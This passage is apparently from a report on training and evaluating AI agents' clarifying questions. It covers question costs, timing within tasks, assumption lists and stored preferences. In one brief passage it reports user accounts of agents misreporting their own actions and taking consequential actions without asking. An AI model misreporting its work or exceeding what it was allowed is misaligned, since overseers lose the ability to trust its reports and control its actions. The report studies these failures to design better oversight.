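A developer can also set a budget for questions instead of a penalty. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trains a coding model to solve as many tasks as possible while keeping its average number of questions within the budget. A budget is easier to understand than a penalty, and the model can still ask three questions about an unclear task if it asks none about a clear one. The method counts each question separately, so the model can't stay within the budget by putting several in one message, as agents with a limit on messages tended to do. But the budget is an average over the training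 tasks, so it doesn't reflect how much a particular user minds being interrupted.

### Telling the model what a question costs

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained one model to follow many different costs by including them in its prompt. The model could answer a question directly, give answers for several interpretations, or ask the user what they meant. Its reward was

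accuracy − α × (clarifying questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The value α is the question cost, and β is a cost for each word the user has to read. Each training conversation used an α of 0, 2 or 20 and a β of 0.1, 0.7 or 5.

Suppose someone asks when the first *Harry Potter* came out, and the model is 90% confident that they mean the book and not the film. A direct answer takes one word, and covering both takes 15. If the model knows both dates, the expected rewards are:

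| Costs | Answer for the book | Ask which one | Give both dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap questions, expensive words (α = 2, β = 5) | 85 | **93** | 25 |
| Expensive questions, cheap words (α = 20, β = 0.1) | 89.9 | 79.9 | **98.5** |
| Both expensive (α = 20, β = 5) | **85** | 75 | 25 |

The model's confidence is the same in each row, but the best choice changes with the penalties. An eagerness setting requires this behavior, which follows the value-of-information rule described earlier.

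Training used self-play, in which one copy of the model acts as the user and another as the assistant:

1. The software picks a question and one of its possible meanings. The simulated user knows the meaning, while the assistant gets only the question, the costs and any background document.
2. The two hold 192 conversations with varying costs. In each, the simulated user gives a final answer based on what the assistant told it.
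3. The software discards conversations with very inaccurate answers, and those where the simulated user ignored the assistant.
4. For each question and pair of costs, it groups the remaining conversations by the assistant's sequence of actions, such as "ask, then answer". It averages the rewards across all the meanings and picks the sequence with the highest average.
5. It trains the assistant on the best conversation with that sequence for each meaning.

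The whole process runs three times, each time with the improved assistant.

Step 4 averages the scores so that the model doesn't learn from lucky guesses. If the book and the film are equally likely and the penalty per word is close to zero, a correct guess scores about 100, while asking at α = 20 scores about 80. Training on the single best conversation would teach the model to guess. Averaged over both meanings, guessing scores only about 50, so asking scores higher.

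Berant and colleagues tested training without this averaging. After one round of training on ambiguous trivia questions, the average reward was −11.5 without it and 2.0 with it. On questions about financial documents, the average rewards were much closer, at 44.8 and 45.8.

### How well the model followed the cost

The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They covered AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions, and PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents that only the assistant could read. One ambiguous question in AmbigQA is how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could mean the men's or the women's team. The table shows the average reward over all nine combinations of costs.

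| Method | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with the costs | −34.5 | −15.0 | 11.5 | 42.4 |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | −20.1 | −5.0 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
| Always answering directly | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Always asking once, then answering | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Trained model | 6.6 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 |

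The untrained model did worse when it was given the penalties than when it always answered directly, even when it had to write out an estimated reward for each option. The trained model did best in every column.

But part of the improvement came from better answers rather than better decisions about when to ask. Berant and colleagues also trained a model only on good direct answers. On AmbigQA, it scored 3.6 on ambiguous questions and 31.0 on clear ones. Learning to choose between answering and asking therefore added about 3 points on the ambiguous questions and almost nothing on the clear ones. The comparison is less clean on PACIFIC, because the model trained on direct answers still often listed several answers there.

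The trained model also asked better clarifying questions. One PACIFIC question was about the year in which a certain cost was below 100 million, but the table listed that cost under two categories. The untrained model asked what the user meant by "less than 100 million", got no useful information and gave the wrong year. The trained model asked which category the user meant and gave the right year.

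A setting has to improve average results and also move behavior in the intended direction. The next table shows how often each model asked for clarification on AmbigQA as the question cost rose.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Prompted Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 30% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked about twice as often when the cost of a question was high as when it was zero, so an operator who raised the cost to protect users' time would have got more questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked less as the cost rose, though it adjusted less than the trained model. It also gave several answers in at least 58% of conversations at every word cost, which helps explain why its average reward on ambiguous questions was −19.9. Both Gemini models date from 2025, and the improvement between them suggests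 that newer models may follow a stated cost without special training. Testing that before paying for a training run would be sensible.

When the trained model was given a cost it hadn't seen in training, its ask rate fell between its rates at the neighboring costs it had been trained on. An operator could therefore train on a few costs and offer more levels, or adjust a level later without retraining.

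How much the setting changed behavior still depended on the model. On PACIFIC, the trained version of Gemma 2 2B asked in 35% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking and 12% when the penalty was high. For Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference a user would barely notice. Half of the PACIFIC questions were ambiguous, so even with no penalty, Qwen was still guessing on most of the ambiguous ones.

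Results for individual questions were also weaker than the averages suggest. Berant and colleagues determined the best sequence of actions for each question at each cost, then checked whether the model changed its behavior on the right questions. When α rose from 0 to 20, the model made 45% of the changes it should have made on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. Of the changes it did make, 49% and 58% were correct. A user who asks for fewer interruptions would get fewer, but the model would often skip clarifying questions worth asking or ask ones that weren't.

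The experiment is also much simpler than agent work. The model answered questions but couldn't take actions. It could ask at most one clarifying question, so it never had to decide whether to ask another. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), which trains models to work out what a person is referring to, finds that a policy's ability to stop asking shows up only in cases that need at least two questions. That study allows up to three questions but tests every policy with a single penalty per question.

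Every question also had the same stakes, because a correct answer was always worth 100 points. The training therefore didn't teach the model that a high penalty for asking should stop it from asking about a lunch menu but not about a salary report. An operator who trained an agent this way would still need the fixed rules for actions the agent can't undo.

### Rewarding useful questions

Besides following the setting, an agent has to recognize what information is missing and ask for it in a way that gets a useful answer. CIGAsk, a method Li and colleagues published in September 2026, has separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask. The reward for when to ask is the bonus described above, which requires training data with each question already labeled as clear or ambiguous. A model gets no bonus for correctly not asking about a clear question, so it can't earn the bonus just by never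 asking.

The reward for what to ask measures how much the user's reply helps. A separate copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply. The reward is

0.3 × ln(probability with the reply ÷ probability without it)

with upper and lower limits on the logarithm. If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the question earns 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. If the reply changes nothing, it earns 0.

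In one PACIFIC example, a prompted model responded to a question about a tax figure with "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the original question, and the model gave the wrong number. The trained model asked which period the user meant. The user specified the end of 2019, and the model answered correctly.

The table shows the effect of each reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. All versions also earned points for accurate answers.

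| Extra rewards | Answer accuracy | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Useful replies | 73.6% | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Asking at the right time | 74.4% | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 79.5% | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Rewarding useful replies wasn't enough to get the model to ask questions, presumably because a model that rarely asks rarely earns the reward. The bonus for timing fixed this problem, and using both rewards together gave the best answers.

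The 26% in the last row means that most of the model's clarifying questions would be unnecessary, because only about 16% of PACIFIC questions are ambiguous. In 100 questions, it would ask for clarification on about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. Gemma 2 9B, trained with the same rewards, asked far fewer unnecessary questions. It sought clarification on about 81% of the ambiguous questions and only 3% of the clear ones.

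Li and colleagues compare that version with the model from Berant and colleagues, which also started from Gemma 2 9B. They report 77.4% accuracy for CIGAsk and 72.6% for the earlier model. But the earlier model was tested on equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, and clear ones are easier. With 16% ambiguous questions, its scores would average about 77.3%, nearly the same as CIGAsk's. The earlier model also asks for clarification on fewer of the ambiguous questions (43%), but this is partly intentional, because the figure averages over different costs of asking and the model is meant to ask less when that cost is high. CIGAsk may well be better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but it has no adjustable setting.

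### Training a separate model to ask

Deng and colleagues trained only the small model that writes the agent's clarifying questions, mentioned in the previous section, and not the agent itself. This model reads the conversation and the agent's tool results, then either asks the user a question or does nothing. Its reward for asking is the change in the probability it assigns to the user's true goal after the user replies, averaged over the words of the goal. Doing nothing earns 0, so the model should learn to ask only when the reply is likely to help.

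Deng and colleagues trained the model on retail tasks, then tested it on new retail tasks and on airline bookings with five different agents. They presented the results at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.6% | 0 |
| An untrained 8-billion-parameter model | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| The trained 1.7-billion-parameter model | 27.3% | 1.2 |

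The trained model asked fewer than half as many questions as a larger untrained one and was more useful. It also worked with agents it hadn't trained with, so an operator could pair such a model with a commercial agent that the operator can't retrain. The gain was small, partly because missing information wasn't the main obstacle. The agent used for most of the tests completed only 18% of tasks even with the user's full instructions.

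The agent completed 17.8% of tasks when trained with the information-gain reward, 15.4% when it asked no questions, and 13.2% when the reward was a language model's rating of question quality. The quality rating may have rewarded clear, polite questions even when they wasted the user's time.

Deng and colleagues had the model being trained estimate the probabilities, while Li and colleagues used a fixed copy of the model. When Li and colleagues tried using the model being trained, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 60.7%, and the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous questions. They suggest that the reward becomes unreliable because it shifts as the model changes. Deng and colleagues' reward rose steadily during training, with no sign of this problem. The two studies used different tasks and models, so it isn't clear which approach is safer in general.

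Neither reward accounts for the user's time. A developer could subtract a penalty for each question from the reward, so that the model asks only if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. The model would again learn one fixed threshold unless it also received the penalty as an input, as in Berant and colleagues' experiment.

Both methods also depend on how the simulated user answers. If it reveals the goal in response to a generic question, the model earns a high reward without learning to ask a specific one, so Deng and colleagues used a strict simulated user that answered only specific, relevant questions. A simulated user that often answers incorrectly can make the model ask too little, possibly because the model learns that asking doesn't help. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, it replied correctly in only one of eight cases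 they checked by hand. The model trained with it asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87% for the model trained with GPT-4o.

### Training on programming and database tasks

Elfeki and colleagues tested whether training could improve an agent's questions in longer tasks. They trained separate versions of Qwen3 32B for database and programming tasks, using 120 HiL-Bench tasks and the step rewards described above, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. After training, both versions asked more relevant questions, resolved more blockers and completed more tasks.

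The last result is encouraging because training rewarded the agent only for its questions, not for completing the task, and the answers still helped it do the work.

An agent trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, although the improvements were smaller than in the kind of task it had trained on. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the agent learned a general ability to detect when it can't resolve something alone. That's plausible, but every task in both sets has several blockers and uses the same tool for asking about them, so at least part of the improvement could come from the agent simply learning to expect missing information.

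For the same reason, the training never rewarded the agent for asking no questions about a complete task. An agent trained this way might look for gaps in ordinary requests that don't have any. Adding complete tasks and penalizing questions about them, as Li and colleagues did, would address this.

The step rewards also penalize needless questions less than Ask-F1 does. Suppose a task has four blockers. An agent that asks 16 questions and finds all four earns 4 × 0.3 − 12 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.0. An agent that finds two blockers with two questions earns 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1. The rewards are almost equal, but the first agent has an Ask-F1 of 40% and the second has 67%. A user who dislikes interruptions would see a much bigger difference between the agents than the rewards reflect.

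### Following preferences written in words

Sun and colleagues came closest to training a long-task agent to follow an eagerness setting. Their agent either found the functions that had to be changed to fix a bug or researched questions on the web. They shortened the bug reports from an average of 194 words to 11 and gave the full versions to a simulated user.

Each simulated user also had one of 20 preferences about questions, written in words. The agent trained on 12 of these. Four of them resemble levels of an eagerness setting:

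| The user's preference | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|
| Ask at least three times | 1 for each time short of three |
| Ask only at the beginning | 1 for asking later |
| Try first, and ask only when stuck | 0.1 for each question that doesn't show this |
| Never ask | 1 for asking at all |

The agent could earn up to 1 point for completing the task. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would have taken extra work to answer, such as reading the code. If all its questions were easy to answer, it gained 0.05.

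The sizes of the reward for success and the penalty for ignoring a preference determine how firmly the agent learns each preference. Suppose the user never wants questions, but the agent will certainly fail without an answer and certainly succeed with one. If the agent asks, it gains 1 point for succeeding and loses 1 for ignoring the preference, so it has almost no reason to obey. A developer who wants the agent to always obey "never ask" must make the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain by asking.

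The table shows the results on the bug reports. "Low effort" is the share of sessions where the agent's questions were all easy to answer. A session doesn't count as low effort if the agent failed without asking anything.

| Model | Task score | Low effort | Followed the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (Seed-OSS-36B) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Trained only on task success | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
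| Trained on success, effort and preferences | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training only on success made the model better at the task but worse at following preferences. Adding the other rewards corrected the preference problem with almost no loss in task score. The trained agent asked about all of the vague bug reports, up from half, and still asked about few of the complete ones.

However, the 89.3% doesn't show that the agent follows an eagerness setting, because Sun and colleagues calculated it only from sessions where the agent asked at least one question. For a user who never wants questions, every such session breaks the preference, and the calculation excludes the sessions where the agent obeyed. If the 100% ask rate on vague reports covers all 20 preferences, the agent also questioned the users who had told it not to.

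The agent also did well on the eight preferences it wasn't trained on, but they all concern the form of a question, such as writing it in Italian, avoiding commas or including a joke. These results don't show whether the agent would follow a new instruction about how often to ask.

Sun and colleagues then tested the agent with 33 people who had programming experience. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the untrained model and GPT-5, and people considered the number of questions about right in 79% of its sessions. They scored it 3.75 overall, against 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved 71% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 85%, so people seem to have valued the way it worked with them. Some complained about generic or excessive questions, and about the agent going in circles when they couldn't supply a detail.

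### An adjustable cost for long tasks

No published study appears to have trained an agent for long tasks on an adjustable question cost. The existing experiments each cover part of the problem:

| Study | Tasks | What the user can change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Berant and colleagues | Short questions | Numerical costs for questions and words |
| Li and colleagues | Short questions | Nothing |
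| Deng and colleagues | Retail and airline service | Nothing |
| Elfeki and colleagues | Programming and databases | Nothing |
| Sun and colleagues | Finding bugs and web research | Preferences in words |

Combining them seems feasible. A developer could state a penalty per question in the agent's prompt, vary it between training tasks, and subtract it from the reward each time the agent asks a question. The tasks would need to include both complete and incomplete instructions, and possible mistakes of different severity, so that the agent learns to consider more than the penalty.

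The main obstacle is probably computing time. Berant and colleagues' method runs 192 conversations for each of 1,776 AmbigQA questions in each of three rounds, or about a million conversations in total. That is manageable when each lasts a few sentences, but a million agent tasks at ten minutes each would add up to 19 years of running time, even if many ran at once. A developer would have to use far fewer attempts per task, which makes it harder to tell whether the agent succeeded because it asked a good question or because it guessed luckily.

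Training on shorter tasks may help. Sun and colleagues trained their agent only on finding the functions involved in a bug, then tested it on fixing bugs from vague reports. Its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.1 to 1.8. On complete reports, its success rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%. These figures are rough because they come from 100 tasks, but they suggest that an agent can learn to ask questions on shorter tasks and do so on longer ones. No one has tested whether it would also keep following a question cost.

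Training a separate model to ask questions, as Deng and colleagues did, might take even less compute. Their model has only 1.7 billion parameters, and its reward comes from the user's reply, so it can learn from a question without waiting for the agent to finish the task. An operator could give this model the penalty for asking along with the conversation and leave the agent unchanged.

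## Timing questions within a task and across sessions

An answer is worth less once the agent has done work that depends on it. If the user names the right competitor before the agent starts a briefing, the agent writes one briefing. If the user names it afterwards, the agent may have to write two. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* expresses this as an upper limit:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

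Here C runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agent's work already depends on the missing information. The limit assumes that the agent can't undo that work. In the earlier example, knowing the right competitor was worth 9 minutes of the user's time. Once C reaches 0.5, the answer is worth at most 4.5 minutes. An agent on the "Balanced" level, which has a threshold of 5 minutes, would therefore ask at the start but not at that point.

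### What happened when answers came late

To measure this effect, the researchers took 84 of LHAW's incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information partway through, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. The agents couldn't ask for the missing information. The experiment had 6,048 runs with four models, including runs with complete instructions and runs where the information never came.

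The table shows pass@3 (success in at least one of three attempts). A missing goal leaves it unclear what to deliver, and a missing input leaves it unclear which data to use. Each case is one task attempted by one model.

| Tasks | Missing | Cases | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Goal | 18 | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Tool use | Input | 28 | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
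| Office | Goal | 65 | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Office | Input | 50 | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming | Goal | 21 | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Programming | Input | 24 | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the first row, agents that learned the goal at the 10% point did almost as well as agents with complete instructions (80%), but most of the benefit was gone by the 30% point. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after one or two. In one task, the user wanted data in a spreadsheet-friendly format, and the agents assumed JSON, a format for programs. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at the 90% point, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

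The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of runs. The drop from 78% to 50% is a difference of five cases, from 14 to 9. The office tasks show no effect of timing on goals, probably because agents solved only 20% of them even with complete instructions.

The paper's abstract also claims more than the detailed results support. It says that input information keeps its value until about halfway through a task. On the tool-use tasks, though, the benefit of learning the input fell from 13 percentage points when 10% of the way through the task to 3 points at 30%, about the same proportional loss as for goals. The programming results support the claim better, but goal information also kept much of its value there. The study is therefore stronger evidence for asking early than for giving goals and inputs different deadlines.

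On the programming tasks, agents that got the answer at the 90% point still did clearly better than agents that never got it, whichever type of information was missing. This contradicts the abstract's other claim, that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The clearest result supporting that claim, for missing inputs on the tool-use tasks, is a difference of about two cases out of 28. Late answers may be more useful in programming because an agent can edit the code and run the tests again. An agent that notices missing information late in a programming task should usually still ask.

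Late answers waste work even when the agent recovers. By the 10% point of the programming tasks, agents had taken an average of 0.7 actions that an agent with complete instructions wouldn't have taken, and by the 90% point the average was 10.4. Some of those actions were useful exploration, so these figures are upper limits on the wasted work.

### When models ask without a schedule

In another 300 sessions, three models could choose when to ask about incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although the prompt warned that critical information might be missing.

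The researchers conclude that the models ask about goals far too late. That's probably true of tasks like the tool-use ones, but these sessions used office tasks, where the timing of goal information made no measurable difference. Asking earlier also isn't enough to ensure that a model completes the task. GPT-5.2 asked earlier and more often than Claude but completed only 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%.

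### What to ask first and what to look up first

An agent can't ask all its questions at the start, because it doesn't yet know about some of the gaps in its information. In HiL-Bench, for example, most gaps became apparent only during the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for the Seattle Aquarium. The ticket price turned out to depend on the day of the visit and on whether the visitor lived in Washington State. Neither the user nor the agent could easily have known beforehand that those details mattered.

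Whether to look before asking depends on how likely the search is to succeed and how much the delay costs. Suppose an answer is worth V now, a question costs c, a brief search has a chance s of finding the answer, and waiting for the search loses a share d of the answer's value. Asking now has a net value of V − c. Searching first has a net value of (1 − d)V − (1 − s)c, ignoring the cost of the search itself. Searching first is better if

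s × c > d × V

In this example, V = 9 minutes and c = 5 minutes. If the agent needs a sales file that is probably in the project folder, s might be 0.8 and d might be 0.05. The saving is 4 minutes and the loss is 0.45 minutes, so the agent should search. If the agent doesn't know which competitor the user means and the answer is unlikely to be in the files, s might be 0.1 and d might be 0.2. The saving is then 0.5 minutes and the loss is 1.8 minutes, so the agent should ask immediately.

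OpenAI's planning instructions for Codex use a similar division. *Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)*, a revision of those instructions, tells the agent to look first for facts it can discover and to ask early about preferences it can't. This is a little more precise than separating goals from inputs, because last month's report may show which format the user wants, but no file will show which of two sales forecasts the user trusts.

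A reasonable practice for most tasks would be:

1. Ask about an unclear goal before doing any work that depends on it.
2. Look briefly for missing inputs, without changing anything, and ask for those that don't turn up. If the look takes only a few seconds, do it first and put all the questions in one message.
3. When a new gap appears during the work, ask before the first step that depends on it. Until then, continue with other steps and save the question in case more come up.
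4. Near the end, finish a draft and ask about it, unless the next step is one that the agent can't undo.

A question can also become more disruptive as a task goes on. A user who has just typed a request is still at the keyboard and thinking about it, but a question an hour later may interrupt a meeting. An operator could therefore set the "Balanced" threshold at 2 minutes for the opening questions and 5 minutes after that. The lower opening threshold matters most when the user is about to leave, because the opening questions may be the only ones they answer.

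### When nobody can answer

Suppose a user starts a task in the evening and returns in the morning. The task has four parts that take two hours each, and only the last depends on something the user didn't specify. The agent discovers this in the first few minutes and estimates it has a 70% chance of guessing correctly.

| What the agent does | What the user finds in the morning |
|---|---|
| Stops and waits | A question and almost no work |
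| Does the unaffected parts | Three finished parts and a question |
| Also does the last part in a form the user can reverse | Three finished parts and a draft with a 70% chance of being right |
| Completes everything and lists its assumptions | Four finished parts, with a 30% chance that the last one is wrong and already in use |

If the parts are independent, doing the unaffected ones is better than stopping, and it gives the user more time to reply. The agent can then usually make a reversible version of the rest. It can save an e-mail as a draft, move files to an archive instead of deleting them, or put code in a separate copy of the project. It should still list its assumptions so the user knows what to check. If no reversible version exists, as with a payment that has to go out overnight, the agent should leave that part undone.

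Reversible choices become harder to reverse as the agent builds on them. If three later steps use the same guess about a competitor and the guess is wrong, the user has to discard all three. The agent should leave steps that depend on a guess until last and record which ones they are.

OpenAI's *Collaboration Style* (2026), a set of instructions for Codex's "Execute" mode, comes closest to the last row of the table. Under these instructions, Codex asks no questions, makes sensible assumptions, keeps working and briefly states the assumptions in its final message. For large tasks, it also keeps a checklist of what is done, what is next and what is blocked. The instructions have no rule about reversibility, whereas OpenAI's suggested wording for GPT-6.2 Astra limits assumptions to reversible ones. The Codex instructions limit research to 60 seconds because the user is waiting. This limit makes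 little sense overnight, when a longer search wouldn't keep the user waiting and could replace a guess.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI has Codex treat a suggestion as accepted if the user doesn't react to it, even though the user may not have read it.

### Whether users check a list of assumptions

People often miss assumptions that an agent doesn't point out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, a program that displays a web agent's plan, actions and screenshots. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they didn't live in Washington, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment.

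The researchers then built an interface with a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from each item to the evidence. Another 12 people judged whether answers were correct, making 48 judgments with this interface and 48 with the ordinary display.

| | Ordinary display | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
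| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface helped people find errors faster, but the difference in accuracy was only two judgments. The increase in misplaced confidence is more worrying. The assumption list may not have caused it, because the interface also put green check marks, some of them wrong, beside requirements the agent had classed as met. The participants all worked at one technology company and judged tasks the researchers had chosen, so they may have cared less about the assumptions than real users would.

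The experiment also couldn't show whether people correct such lists, because participants couldn't edit them. Three participants disagreed with assumptions and would have changed them for a task of their own, and three asked for changes to the list to affect how the agent did the task. A product could let the user select "finance", change it to "product" and have the agent redo only the steps that depended on it. It should also put the most important assumptions first, since people who skim will probably miss items far down the list.

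A list of assumptions is least reliable for the most serious mistakes. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of problems that occur when people delegate work to agents. The users considered the more severe failures harder to notice. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios and don't measure what people notice, but they're a good reason to keep the rule about irreversible actions even when the agent will list its assumptions.

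The list can also be inaccurate. Mittal and colleagues collected 6,623 accounts of such failures from Reddit, and in 10% of them the agent had misreported its own actions. The software should therefore record each assumption when the agent makes it, so that the list doesn't depend on the agent's report at the end. In 4.2% of the accounts the agent took a consequential action without asking, and in 1.2% it asked when it should have carried on. People post about what annoys them most, so these figures don't show how common either error is.

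### Asking once for many tasks

Within a single task, a permanent record of the user's replies almost eliminated repeated questions in the experiment on memory-guided review. Across tasks, storing answers also changes which questions are worth asking, because the agent can reuse them. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seat preference. Asking about it carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing it improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking never asks, however many flights the user takes. Over four bookings the answer is worth 0.20, so asking once is worthwhile.

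The agent should add up the expected gains from all the future tasks in which it would use the answer, then subtract the time lost by asking once, c. If every use gains the same amount g, the agent should ask when it expects more than c/g uses, which is three in this example. For the chart in the earlier specification, knowing whether the user prefers bars or lines was worth 1.2 minutes, too little for a question at the "Balanced" level. If the user will want five such charts and the preference is the same for all of them, the answer is worth 6 minutes and the agent should ask.

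The agent can still wait to ask until the first task that needs the answer, such as the first flight booking, as long as it counts the later bookings when it decides whether to ask. Wang and colleagues calculated an ideal schedule using the hidden preferences and the actual future tasks. Under that schedule, the agent never had to ask about a preference of this type before the first task that used it.

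Their own method estimates how often each type of task will come up and uses sample tasks to test how much an answer would change the agent's choice. It then subtracts the effort of answering and a penalty for revealing personal information. They tested it on simulated users with 27 preferences each, who booked travel, shopped and scheduled meetings. Over 20 tasks, 34% of the preferences that were worth asking about and fit within the limit on questions were worth asking about only because the answers would be used repeatedly. A rule that counted only the benefit to the current task acquired 5.1% of these repeated-use preferences, while the new method acquired 80.3%.

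The overall benefit was much smaller than that contrast suggests. The next table covers ten tasks, each worth up to 1 point. The net score deducts points for asking questions.

| Method | Questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 0 | 6.29 |
| Valuing the current task only | 2.0 | 6.66 |
| Counting future tasks | 3.7 | 6.76 |
| Asking about everything | 13.5 | 4.92 |

Counting future tasks nearly doubled the number of questions for a gain of about 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. The gain over 20 tasks was clearer, at 0.26 points, among users who had preferences that were useful only when reused. The method also asked too many questions. About 39% of them brought no benefit within the ten tasks, and the ideal schedule acquired fewer than half of the reuse-dependent preferences. An operator could use the rule for an assistant that books travel every week, but with a more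 conservative estimate of future uses.

All of these results come from one small model and simulated users whose preferences never changed. When a real user's preferences change, an agent that keeps reusing the old answer makes the same mistake each time.

### When a stored answer no longer applies

A stored answer can keep an agent from asking again when a user's preferences have changed. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) had agents learn the preferences of simulated users, then changed those preferences. One agent could ask before acting and store the answers, but it couldn't learn from corrections. Once its memory contained a confident note, it no longer detected ambiguity and rarely asked. The table compares its success on household and office chores, such as fetching a favorite drink, with that of agents that had other ways to learn.

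| Agent | Before preferences changed | After preferences changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Asks and learns from corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the agent with old answers did worse than an agent with no memory in one setting. In the other, online shopping, it did better, scoring 56% compared with 27%. Corrections helped in both settings, but they require the user to notice the mistake, which the simulated users always did.

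An answer can also be current but not fit a new situation. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a user named Kate asks for Coke, and the agent later brings her Coke when she is sleepy and would prefer tea. Similarly, a user who answered "finance" when the agent asked who should get a sales report hasn't said who should get a report on staff complaints.

Agents struggle to work out which stored facts a change affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios and found that models often accept outdated assumptions in a request and struggle to see that one change should invalidate related memories. If a user moves from finance to marketing, an agent may update the job title but keep sending reports to the old team. *PACMI* (2026) addresses this by recording which facts depend on which others, so that new evidence about one can mark related facts as doubtful before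 the agent uses them. Its 100 test cases come with those links already labeled, but an agent in ordinary use would have to find the links itself.

An agent can store each answer to a clarifying question with its date and the request that prompted it. For a similar request with little at stake, it can reuse the answer and say so: "I used a bar chart, as you asked in March." Before taking an action it can't undo, it should check whether anything relevant has changed since the answer or differs in the new case, and ask again if it has real doubt about the action's target.

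### Learning how often a user wants to be asked

An agent could also learn the eagerness setting from past sessions. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can infer how a user likes to work, including how often the user wants to confirm steps. They defined 31 preferences and had GPT-4.1 play users who showed a preference through their behavior without stating it. They compared agents given a sample of past interaction and instructions to infer the preference with agents given neither.

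With the history and the instructions, the agents' average score for matching the preference rose from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5 (18.5%). Ratings of the user's overall experience and six related qualities rose by an average of 7.6%. The improvement in matching varied by model, from 32% for Gemini 3 Flash to 4% for Kimi K2. The four models being tested also served as the judges. Their ratings agreed moderately to strongly with those of five people, but this comparison covered only 20 interactions.

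These results don't show that an agent can infer a good threshold for asking questions, because they cover many aspects of working style together, and confirming a step is closer to a permission prompt than to a clarifying question. An agent can also misread a user's behavior. A user who answers every question with "whatever you think" may want fewer questions or better ones. Someone who never corrects the agent may be satisfied or may not have noticed its mistakes.

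An agent that detects a pattern should therefore suggest a new level and let the user decide. It might write, "You've left my last five formatting questions to me. Should I stop asking about formatting?" The user has to answer one extra question, but the displayed level stays accurate and the change applies only to formatting, so the agent will still ask who should get the salary report.

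## Testing whether the setting works

If an agent asks fewer questions at "Keep going" than at "Check with me", the setting affects its behavior, but the agent may be skipping necessary questions and still asking unnecessary ones. To find out, an operator has to test every level on tasks where the agent should ask and on tasks where it has no reason to.

### The matched-task test

Each task in the test has two versions that differ in one detail. For a user who works with finance and product, "Send the sales report to finance" is complete and "Send the sales report to the team" has a gap. If the agent regularly asks about the second and not the first, the gap must be the reason, because nothing else has changed. The procedure is:

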